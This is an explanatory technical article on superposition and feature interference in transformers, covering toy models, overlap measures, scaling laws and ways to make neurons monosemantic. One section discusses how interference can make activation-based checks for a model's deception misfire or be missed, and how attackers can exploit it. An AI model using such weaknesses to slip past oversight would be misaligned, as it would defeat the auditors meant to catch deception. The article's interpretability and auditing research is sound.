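# Reducing feature interference in transformers through architecture and training objectives

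## Features, superposition and interference in a transformer

Feature interference occurs when a neural network stores two concepts along overlapping directions, so that one disturbs the reading of the other. It is mainly a problem for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, because a transformer appears to track far more properties of its input than its internal vectors have coordinates. The overlap makes it harder to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. One response is to search for the overlapping directions in the trained model without changing it. Another is to change the architecture or the training objective so that fewer directions overlap or the overlap does less harm. Judging such a change requires some vocabulary, a few measures, and care about what to hold equal between the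 two models being compared.

### The residual stream, neurons and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each of the two computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of all updates so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). This running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

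The update from an MLP layer has the form

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where *h* is the residual stream vector. The matrix $W_1$ maps *h* to a longer vector, the function σ acts on each entry of that longer vector separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to *d* numbers. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. The simplest choice of σ is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.

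A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a city. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the activation vector as a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each weighted by the feature's strength $x_i$. A later layer can then read a feature with a dot product, which is what a row of a weight matrix computes. This model has decent support, since simple linear classifiers recover many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes a network's behaviour in the expected way.

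Describing each feature as a single direction is also incomplete. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do calendar arithmetic. A circle needs a plane, so such features have to be described as nearly orthogonal subspaces instead of lines. Most work on interference still assumes one direction per feature.

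### Superposition and interference

A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions. It has room for vastly more directions that are almost orthogonal: for any fixed tolerance on the cosine between them, the number that fit grows exponentially with *d*. Superposition is the use of this extra room, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The price is interference. If all the directions have unit length, the dot product that should return the strength of feature *i* in fact returns

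$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the true strength and the sum is the interference. A term in the sum is zero when the two directions are orthogonal or when feature *j* is off.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if they are represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are (1, −0.5, −0.5). A ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), which recovers the feature values exactly.

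Now let the first two features be active together. Their vectors add up to a vector that points directly away from the third, and the readouts are (0.5, 0.5, −1). The ReLU clears the false signal on the third feature, but it leaves the two active ones at half their true strength. Extra gain is no remedy: doubling the output would repair this case and make a lone feature read 2. Unequal strengths are worse. With the first feature at 1 and the second at 0.4, the second reads 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the ReLU deletes it. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and nothing remains to read. (Some of this damage lies in the reading. A decoder that knew at most two features were active could work out the right answer from the combined vector, and compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, supplies algorithms for doing so. A dot product followed by a ReLU cannot.)

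In a realistic space the interference is a sum of many small terms, and its size depends on how many features are active at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, separates two kinds of damage. An inactive feature picks up false signal from all *k* active ones, while an active feature suffers distortion from the other *k* − 1. For *m* features with random directions and strengths of at most 1, and with no other noise, Vompa proves that

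$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

dimensions are enough to keep every readout within ε of the truth, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Take 16,384 features, ten of them active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The formula asks for about 1,200 dimensions, and for twice that when twenty features are active. This covers a typical combination of features. A guarantee for every possible combination is much dearer, since the dimensions it needs grow roughly with the square of *k*. Nor is all overlap harmful. "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together, and if their directions lean the same way, each one's interference helps with the reading of the other.

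### Why a mixed neuron does not prove superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one. This distinction only makes sense where individual coordinates are meaningful, and the MLP layer and the residual stream differ in this respect.

The activation function in the MLP layer acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The activation function therefore treats a feature that lies along an axis differently from one that lies between axes, and training can make use of the difference. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it possible for features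 to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

Nothing of the kind happens in the residual stream. Every component reads from it through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. One could rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to each of those matrices, and end up with a model that computes the same function with entirely different coordinates. (Standard layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each read, spoils this slightly.)

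Trained transformers can favour particular coordinates even where their architecture does not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. The extremes persisted under a version of layer normalisation with no preferred axes. The researchers then trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all the layers' computations. It predicted text just as well, and the extremes disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates where the layers did their computations. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause, because it rescales the gradient of each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) supports this explanation with a different experiment.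 Singh trained pairs of transformers whose query and key matrices (the weights that decide where attention goes) initially differed only by a rotation with no effect on the output. Each pair stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

Polysemanticity differs from superposition because a rotation changes how features line up with the neurons, but not the angles between features. For example, a layer might have two neurons, both with enough positive bias that the ReLU passes everything, and two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These features are not in superposition, since there are no more features than dimensions and their directions are orthogonal, so neither interferes with reading the other. But each feature moves both neurons, which makes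 both neurons polysemantic. A 45-degree rotation would align each feature with its own neuron, which no rotation could do for three features in two neurons.

Superposition among neurons implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that no human has a word for, and a neuron that tracks one of those could easily seem to respond to unrelated things. They treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and note that researchers dispute how polysemantic these models are. A change to a transformer can make its neurons less polysemantic merely by aligning features with the neuron axes, without reducing any overlap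 between the features.

### The 2022 toy models

The hypothesis owes much of its standing to networks so small that the experimenters knew every feature in advance. In the basic experiment of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues squeezed *n* features through a layer of *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and trained the network to reproduce its input:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

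Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of each feature's squared error weighted by its importance $I_i$, which represents how much the feature helps with the task.

With 20 features, 5 dimensions and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next, a version without the ReLU always gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were always active. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in directions that were not at right angles to one another, starting with the less important features. In a smaller run with five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features at right angles when the data was dense. At 80% sparsity it kept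 four, as two pairs of opposite vectors (antipodal pairs), and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon.

The ReLU makes superposition possible because it discards negative interference. In the linear network, every overlapping pair of features adds a penalty of $I_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ to the loss, so representing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss. With a ReLU and a single feature active at full strength, the penalty becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$. At zero bias, this is zero whenever the dot product is negative, and a slightly negative bias also removes the penalty for small positive overlaps. As the data gets sparser, inputs with more than one active feature become rarer, so the favourable single-feature case increasingly dominates.

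To see what happens to a single feature, the team put two features into one dimension and varied their sparsity and relative importance. The network can drop the second feature, give it the whole dimension, or store it opposite the first. Without biases, the average losses are simple to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active and *r* the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Dropping the second feature gives an average loss of *rp*/3. Storing the two as an antipodal pair causes loss only when both are active, so the average loss is (1 + *r*)*p*²/6. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when *p* is below about 0.18, and above that the network does better to drop the second feature. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but above it the network does better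 to drop the first. The trained networks followed the same pattern, with sharp switches between the three outcomes.

The arrangement also depended on correlation. Features that tend to be active together ended up orthogonal where space allowed, while features that are rarely active together shared a direction. Training therefore tends to put overlap where it interferes least, and a large overlap between two features, as measured by the angle between them, may hardly ever cause an error.

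Another experiment showed that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. A network with 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the same network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

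The paper acknowledges that it is uncertain how far these results carry over to language models. The tidy polygons may well be specific to the toy setting, where the features are mostly independent and known beforehand. Nobody has a list of a large model's true features against which to check the theory.

### Why interference matters for safety

Superposition interests researchers partly because it makes models harder to audit. An auditor who could list every feature in a model could try to show, for instance, that the features related to deception play no part in certain circuits. In a network with one feature per neuron, listing the neurons would list the features. With superposition, this method no longer works, and the auditor does not know how many features there are to find.

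Interference also affects simpler checks, such as when an auditor watches for deception by comparing a model's activations with a direction known to represent it. In the pentagon arrangement, each feature has a positive overlap of 0.31 with both of its neighbours, so a harmless neighbour of the deception feature would weakly trigger the check whenever it was active. An average error rate may hide this problem, because the combinations of features that interfere most are rare, and they are also the ones an auditor would least want to miss.

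Interventions have side effects for the same reason. If only the second feature is active in the three-vector example, subtracting the first feature's direction to keep the first feature off raises the second feature's readout from 1 to 1.5. An attacker can exploit this interference by adding small amounts of many unrelated features to distort one important readout. Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input size and found that the vulnerability of their toy networks more than tripled as superposition formed, but they were cautious about attributing adversarial examples in real models to superposition.

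### Measures of overlap and of legibility

The Gram matrix $G = W^{\top}W$ is the most direct record of how feature directions overlap. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of directions *i* and *j*. If the directions are unit vectors, each diagonal entry is 1, and each off-diagonal entry is the factor by which one feature leaks into another. The largest absolute value among the off-diagonal entries is the coherence of the dictionary (the set of directions).

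A different summary takes each feature's single worst overlap and averages over features:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |w_i \cdot w_j|.$$

The mean maximum cosine similarity is the average, over all features, of each feature direction's highest cosine similarity with any other. It is zero when all directions are orthogonal. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and after they moved the directions apart, the value was about 0.15.

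Some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound, from coding theory, says how much. For *N* unit vectors in *d* dimensions, with *N* at least *d*,

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}.$$

The bound follows from the matrix *G*, which has *N* ones on its diagonal and at most *d* nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries must sum to at least *N*²/*d*. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, averaging the remaining squared entries and taking the square root gives the bound. It therefore applies to the root-mean-square overlap as well as the largest one. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions the limit is about 0.035, and adding more features never raises it above 1/√768, about 0.036. No training penalty can push the overlap below this limit while all the features keep their full length, so a model that appears to be below it has dropped features.

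Feature dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures what share of a dimension a feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to unit length and the sum includes *i* itself. In the three-vector example each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. A feature that the network has dropped gets zero.

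The table gives these measures for four arrangements of unit vectors in two dimensions. Each arrangement is symmetric in a way that makes its coherence equal to its mean maximum cosine similarity. The last column is for the case where only one feature is active, at strength 1, and there is no bias.

| Arrangement | Largest overlap | Welch bound | Feature dimensionality | False signal left after a ReLU |
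|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Three, 120 degrees apart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2/3 | None |
| Four, in antipodal pairs | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1/2 | None |
| Five, in a pentagon | 0.81 | 0.61 | 2/5 | 0.31 on each neighbour |

Antipodal pairs have the largest overlap of the four arrangements, yet a ReLU removes their interference completely when only one feature is active at a time. The pentagon has a smaller maximum overlap, but some of its interference passes through the ReLU. The measures miss this difference because they use absolute values or squares, which discard the sign of the overlap, and the ReLU's effect depends on that sign. The geometric measures also ignore how often two features are active together, and averaging each feature's largest overlap does not distinguish a feature that overlaps strongly with one other from a feature that overlaps strongly with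 fifty.

All of these measures also require knowing the feature directions. In a real model, researchers have to estimate them, typically with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as sums of a few dictionary directions. These estimates can be misleading. Engels and colleagues expect a sparse autoencoder to cover a circular feature with many directions at small angles to one another. A cosine measure would count this as severe interference, even though the directions are all parts of a single feature.

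Two other measures assess how easily people can understand the model. The AutoInterp score measures how accurately a language model can predict when a neuron fires from a written description of that neuron. It doesn't require a list of true features, but a polysemantic neuron can score well with a description like "French text or chess moves", and a neuron with one unfamiliar meaning can score badly. The score also depends on which examples are used for testing. Many neurons in the toy networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so they seemed to respond to a single feature at their strongest activations but to a mixture at weaker ones. Because the score only covers neurons, it doesn't measure overlap in the residual stream, where interference might move if a new activation function removed it from the MLP layer.

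A circuit is a set of network parts that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, such as closing a bracket correctly, and its size is the number of those parts. A smaller circuit leaves less to understand. The count depends on what qualifies as a part (an attention head is much bigger than a single weight) and on how closely the circuit has to match the full model. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit may capture only some of the pathways behind a behaviour. The parts of a small circuit are also not necessarily monosemantic, since a neuron that helps close brackets may do unrelated work on other text.

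### What to hold equal

A modified transformer nearly always differs from the ordinary one in more than its interference, and a comparison has to fix something. A size-matched comparison gives the two models the same number of parameters. If the modified one then predicts text less well, its tidier neurons are ambiguous evidence, because a network that represents fewer features has less to overlap. A loss-matched comparison removes that ambiguity by choosing two models that predict equally well, whatever each cost to train. It is the fairest test of whether the new design is easier to understand at a given level of skill, and it can conceal a ruinous bill. The extra compute or size that the modified model needed is the interpretability tax, and a loss-matched result without it is half a result. (Equal loss does not mean equal knowledge, either. One model may be better at grammar and the other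 at rare names.)

A compute-matched comparison gives both models the same number of arithmetic operations in training, which comes closest to the choice a developer faces. Its result can differ from that of a size-matched comparison. Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition helps, perhaps a great deal, when the number of neurons is fixed. But the real constraint is computation, and a design that used little computation on idle neurons could include many more of them. Such a model would use a reasonable amount of compute despite its very large parameter count.

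## What a network gains from overlapping features, and when overlap can be removed for free

If superposition lowers a network's loss, removing it gives up some of that gain. There is good evidence that superposition helps, from experiments on how loss falls as networks get wider and from theorems about how many logical operations a layer can carry out. But in some small networks, neurons respond to several features even though this doesn't lower the loss, and changing the learning rate or the starting weights is enough to separate the features.

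### Weight decay as a control on superposition

The loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of its size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute part of this pattern to overlap between features. They used nearly the same toy network as Elhage and colleagues, which compresses *n* features into *m* dimensions and reconstructs them through a ReLU. In their version, the features differ in frequency instead of importance. Feature *i* is active with probability $p_i$, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and on average one feature is active per input. The largest networks had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

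In the 2022 experiments, superposition formed or failed to form according to the data. Liu and colleagues wanted to vary it while the data stayed the same, and they did so through weight decay, a standard addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Their version can also run in reverse. After the usual gradient step, it changes the direction $W_i$ of each feature by the rule

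$$W_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_i - \eta\gamma\,W_i & \text{if } \gamma \geq 0,\\[4pt] W_i + \eta|\gamma|\left(\dfrac{1}{\lVert W_i\rVert} - 1\right)W_i & \text{if } \gamma < 0, \end{cases}$$

where η is the learning rate and γ sets the strength. A positive γ pulls every direction towards zero, and only features that matter enough to the loss hold out against it. A negative γ pulls every direction towards length 1, including those of rare features that the network would otherwise drop. After training, nearly all lengths were close to either 0 or 1, which makes it easy to count the features that a network represents. With strongly negative γ it represented practically all of them, and with moderately positive γ only about *m*.

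The loss is easy to predict when superposition is weak. The network reproduces the features it has kept and outputs zero for the others, so the loss is the average squared strength of a feature, 4/3, times the total frequency of the features it dropped:

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i.$$

If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$ with α above 1, and features far outnumber dimensions, this sum falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. The decline can be very slow. With α = 1.2, 10,240 features and 100 dimensions, the dropped features account for about a quarter of all activations, and doubling the number of dimensions only lowers their share to about a fifth. Other frequency distributions don't give a power law.

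Under strong superposition, doubling a network's width roughly halves its loss. Liu and colleagues modeled loss as inversely proportional to a power of width, and fitted exponents of 1.01 when feature frequencies declined exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they declined linearly. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

Raising the weight decay reduces interference in this toy network, but it does so by removing the rarer features. Very strong weight decay removed even features that could have had a dimension to themselves.

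### Why the loss falls as one over the width

The argument is simplest when exactly one feature is active. Suppose it is feature *j*, at strength *v*, and all directions have roughly unit length. Output *i* then receives $v(W_i \cdot W_j) + b_i$ and passes on whatever is positive. When features far outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound puts the typical overlap at about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The biases should be slightly negative and of the same order, so that they cancel many of the overlaps without doing much harm to the true signal. One can therefore write each overlap as $a_{ij}/\sqrt{m}$ and each bias as $-\beta_i/\sqrt{m}$, where *a* and β do not change with the width. The squared error on an inactive feature is then

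$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{v\,a_{ij} - \beta_i}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v\,a_{ij} - \beta_i)^2.$$

The reconstruction of the active feature is too small by $\beta_j/\sqrt{m}$, which adds $\beta_j^2/m$ to the loss. Every term has a factor of $1/m$, so the total loss does too. The frequencies only affect the weight of each term, so the exponent hardly depends on them.

The ReLU and the biases don't change the exponent, but without them superposition would not be worthwhile, as in the linear toy network of 2022. For 1,000 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions, a plain dot-product readout of one active feature with value *v* has a total squared error of at least 9*v*² on the other outputs. A network that always output zero would have an error of only *v*². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares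 linear and ReLU readouts for an antipodal pair of yes-or-no features, each active with probability *p*. The best linear readout misses half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout misses only *p*/(1 − *p*) of it, or about 1% when *p* is 1%.

Only a limited number of directions can keep their overlaps this small, since at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 lines in *m* dimensions can all meet at the same angle. In the trained networks, roughly *m*²/2 features had directions longer than 1, and their average squared overlap was close to the theoretical minimum. The rarer features had shorter directions with larger overlaps. If these rarer features dominate the loss, it should fall as $1/m^{2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues found that the measured exponent was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the simple 1/*m* rule held up to an α of about 1.5. They observed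 this rule but did not derive it or solve for the best weights. Making more features active at once raised the loss in proportion but did not change the exponent.

For some features, a network gains nothing by sharing dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied a related model in which each feature gets a share of a dimension between 0 and 1. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, fractional shares are optimal only if a feature's fourth moment is more than three times the square of its second, and then only for features of intermediate importance. If a feature equals +1 or −1 with total probability *p* and is otherwise zero, its fourth moment is 1/*p* times the square of its second, so it meets this criterion only if it is zero more than two thirds of the time. Below the threshold, each feature gets either a whole dimension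 or none.

### Measurements on four families of language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for every token. No token's direction had a length near zero, so by the toy model's standard all the tokens were represented, even though the vocabulary is many times larger than the width. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, with a good deal of noise. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*.

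Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error, so they are penalised for giving the correct token a low probability. When the overlaps are small, one can expand the cross-entropy in powers of them. The first-order term reflects real similarities between tokens, which remain in a wider model. For example, "cats" and "dogs" are both good continuations of "I like". The lowest-order term that shrinks with width is the sum of squared overlaps, so the 1/*m* prediction still holds.

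To test it, the researchers measured each model's loss on four text collections. They fitted a single power of model width to all the results, plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection, because even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

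The match is suggestive but does not establish the mechanism. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so that measurement is not evidence that training arranged the tokens to reduce interference. The wider models in each family are usually deeper as well, so some of the improvement must come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the head, not the intermediate layers. The analysis also treats tokens as the features, but most features of interest to an auditor, such as an intention to deceive, are not tokens.

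If the explanation is right, some training methods may work because they increase superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest this for optimisers that keep training stable without weight decay, and for nGPT, a transformer that trains faster than the standard design. nGPT keeps its hidden states and the rows of its weight matrices at unit length, a constraint that resembles Liu and colleagues' negative weight decay. They did not measure superposition in either case, and both methods also change training in other ways.

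Ordinary language models also don't need a push towards unit length. Liu and colleagues think that cross-entropy may encourage superposition by itself, since giving even an unimportant token a direction that points away from the others lowers the loss. The models may also have enough room, since with 768 dimensions *m*²/2 is about 295,000, several times a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Computing with shared neurons

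The toy network only has to store features and return them. An MLP layer also has to compute new ones, which is harder. A standard test problem is to compute the logical AND of two features, which is true only when both are active. One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two yes-or-no features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Using one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair among *n* features takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 neurons, all of them monosemantic.

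*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the ANDs of pairs of features with far fewer neurons than one per pair. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both A and B approximates the AND of those two features. If both are active, all of these neurons fire. If A and an unrelated feature C are active but B is not, only the neurons also connected to C fire, so the average is small. It equals the fraction of features to which each neuron connects, which is about 1/√*m* for *m* neurons, apart from a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore roughly halves the interference.

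When only a fixed number of features can be active at once, the width this method needs grows as a power of log *n*. If the inputs are also in superposition, the width grows roughly as √*n*. Errors would build up over many layers, so for deeper circuits Hänni and colleagues insert layers that clean up the signal, and the width then grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$. These results describe very large networks. In the simplest case the width grows as $(\log_2 n)^8$, which Shi and colleagues note is about 25 billion for a million features. The direct method needs about 500 billion neurons, so the saving is smaller than the formulas suggest.

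Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how far such compression can go. Their problem asks for a list of *q* particular ANDs in a particular order, and a single architecture must be able to produce any such list, depending on its parameters. The same *q* ANDs can appear in *q*! different orders. Each order is a different function and needs different parameter values, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(*q*!) bits, or roughly *q* log *q*. A network with a fixed number of *m* × *m* layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter has on the order of *m*² bits. It follows that

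$$m \geq c\,\sqrt{q \log q}$$

for some constant *c*, and that *m* neurons can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* features. The limit has the same form if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below one half. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes within a factor of about √(log *q*) of it.

This limit is much tighter than the one on storage, where the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. Superposition still saves many neurons, since it needs little more than √*q* of them, while a network with one neuron per AND needs *q*. But it doesn't save information, because a very wide network with one neuron per AND could store only which two inputs each neuron has. That takes about 2 log₂ *n* bits per neuron, so the total is again of the order of *q* log *q*. In principle, a network with very sparse weights could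 be monosemantic without a longer description.

Both papers assume yes-or-no features with very few active at once. Adler and Shavit's main construction allows two active inputs, and the network it needs grows exponentially as that number rises. Their lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a network for one particular task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues' network uses fewer neurons than the bound would allow for that many outputs. This does not contradict the bound, because "all pairs" is one fixed task that takes no parameters to specify.

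It is less clear that ordinary training finds such solutions. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer of random weights, so the ability to read a feature from a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network that learned a dense circuit for the all-pairs task, whose input weights take only two values. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern of readout weights, and learning that layer's weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

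Another series of experiments, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, shows how much depends on the loss function. Braun and others (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features and got a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and others (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean task with squared error, and the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to a higher power, which punishes large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

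### Cleaner neurons at the same loss

In theory, then, sharing neurons can help when a network has too few of them, but some of the sharing in a trained network may not be useful. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022), the same network reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

Their setup resembles an MLP layer that reads from a residual stream holding more features than dimensions. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features, eight of them active on average, into 64 dimensions. The network must recover the original features using a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024. They activated one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature supplied more than 99.9% of its total response.

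The first networks differed only in learning rate. Low rates produced many neurons that responded to a large share of the features, and high rates produced mostly monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were almost monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues think these solutions lie in separate basins of the loss, so training that settles in one does not move to another.

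The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from firing when it receives only weak interference from other features. The researchers used this to steer training by starting every bias near −1. No neuron fires at that value, so there is no gradient and training cannot begin. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched it off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with comparable loss. It worked about as well as the best setting of an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activations to the loss.

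The effect of steering on the loss depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, steering made no visible difference. With 256, 384 and 512, it made the loss slightly worse. With more than 512, when neurons outnumbered features, the steered networks did better than the unsteered ones. A typical transformer has about four neurons per residual dimension, which would be 256 here, where steering made the loss slightly worse. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but also increased the computation needed to run them. The researchers tried to reduce this computation by removing connections at random, but at equal compute this gave a higher loss than dense layers.

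Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions (65 for 64 dimensions, 33 for 32 and 130 for 128). Together they computed a linear correction to the output. Monosemantic neurons also began to disappear when the average number of features active together reached a quarter of the number of dimensions, and they had almost vanished when it reached twice that number. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but producing them reliably required either a high learning rate or a slow decay of the biases, in addition to negative initial biases.

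None of this reduced the overlap in the 64-dimensional input, because the random matrix that created it never changed. The neurons became better at separating features that were still in superposition. In another version of the task, the output also had only 64 dimensions, and the network again learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. A transformer could in principle have the same structure, with monosemantic MLP neurons reading from and writing to a residual stream full of overlapping features.

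### Neurons shared by chance

Jermyn and colleagues found that low learning rates led to more sharing but did not explain where the sharing came from. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe one possible source, called incidental polysemanticity. They studied an autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. An L1 penalty kept the activations sparse. The full setup appears in an earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

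At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the L1 penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Larger weights grow and smaller ones shrink to zero, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start.

The number of shared neurons follows from counting. Any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with the same favourite neuron, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so one should expect about *n*²/2*m* collisions. In half of these, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and one or both of them lose the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, so the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it. Nothing pushes the two features apart, and the neuron ends up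 with both:

$$\text{expected number of shared neurons} \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this estimate. It gives 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest, where there are sixteen neurons per feature. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons, so adding width is a very inefficient way to remove this kind of polysemanticity.

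Sharing a neuron brings no benefit here, since giving each feature its own would lead to exactly the same loss. The two features' directions are opposite, so the overlap is real and not just a rotation of orthogonal features.

The result relies on training data in which two features are never active together. A reader of the original post objected that features active independently would sometimes cancel out, and predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. Sharing does little harm when features are rare, as with the antipodal pairs in the 2022 toy models. The L1 penalty is also unusual in language models, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

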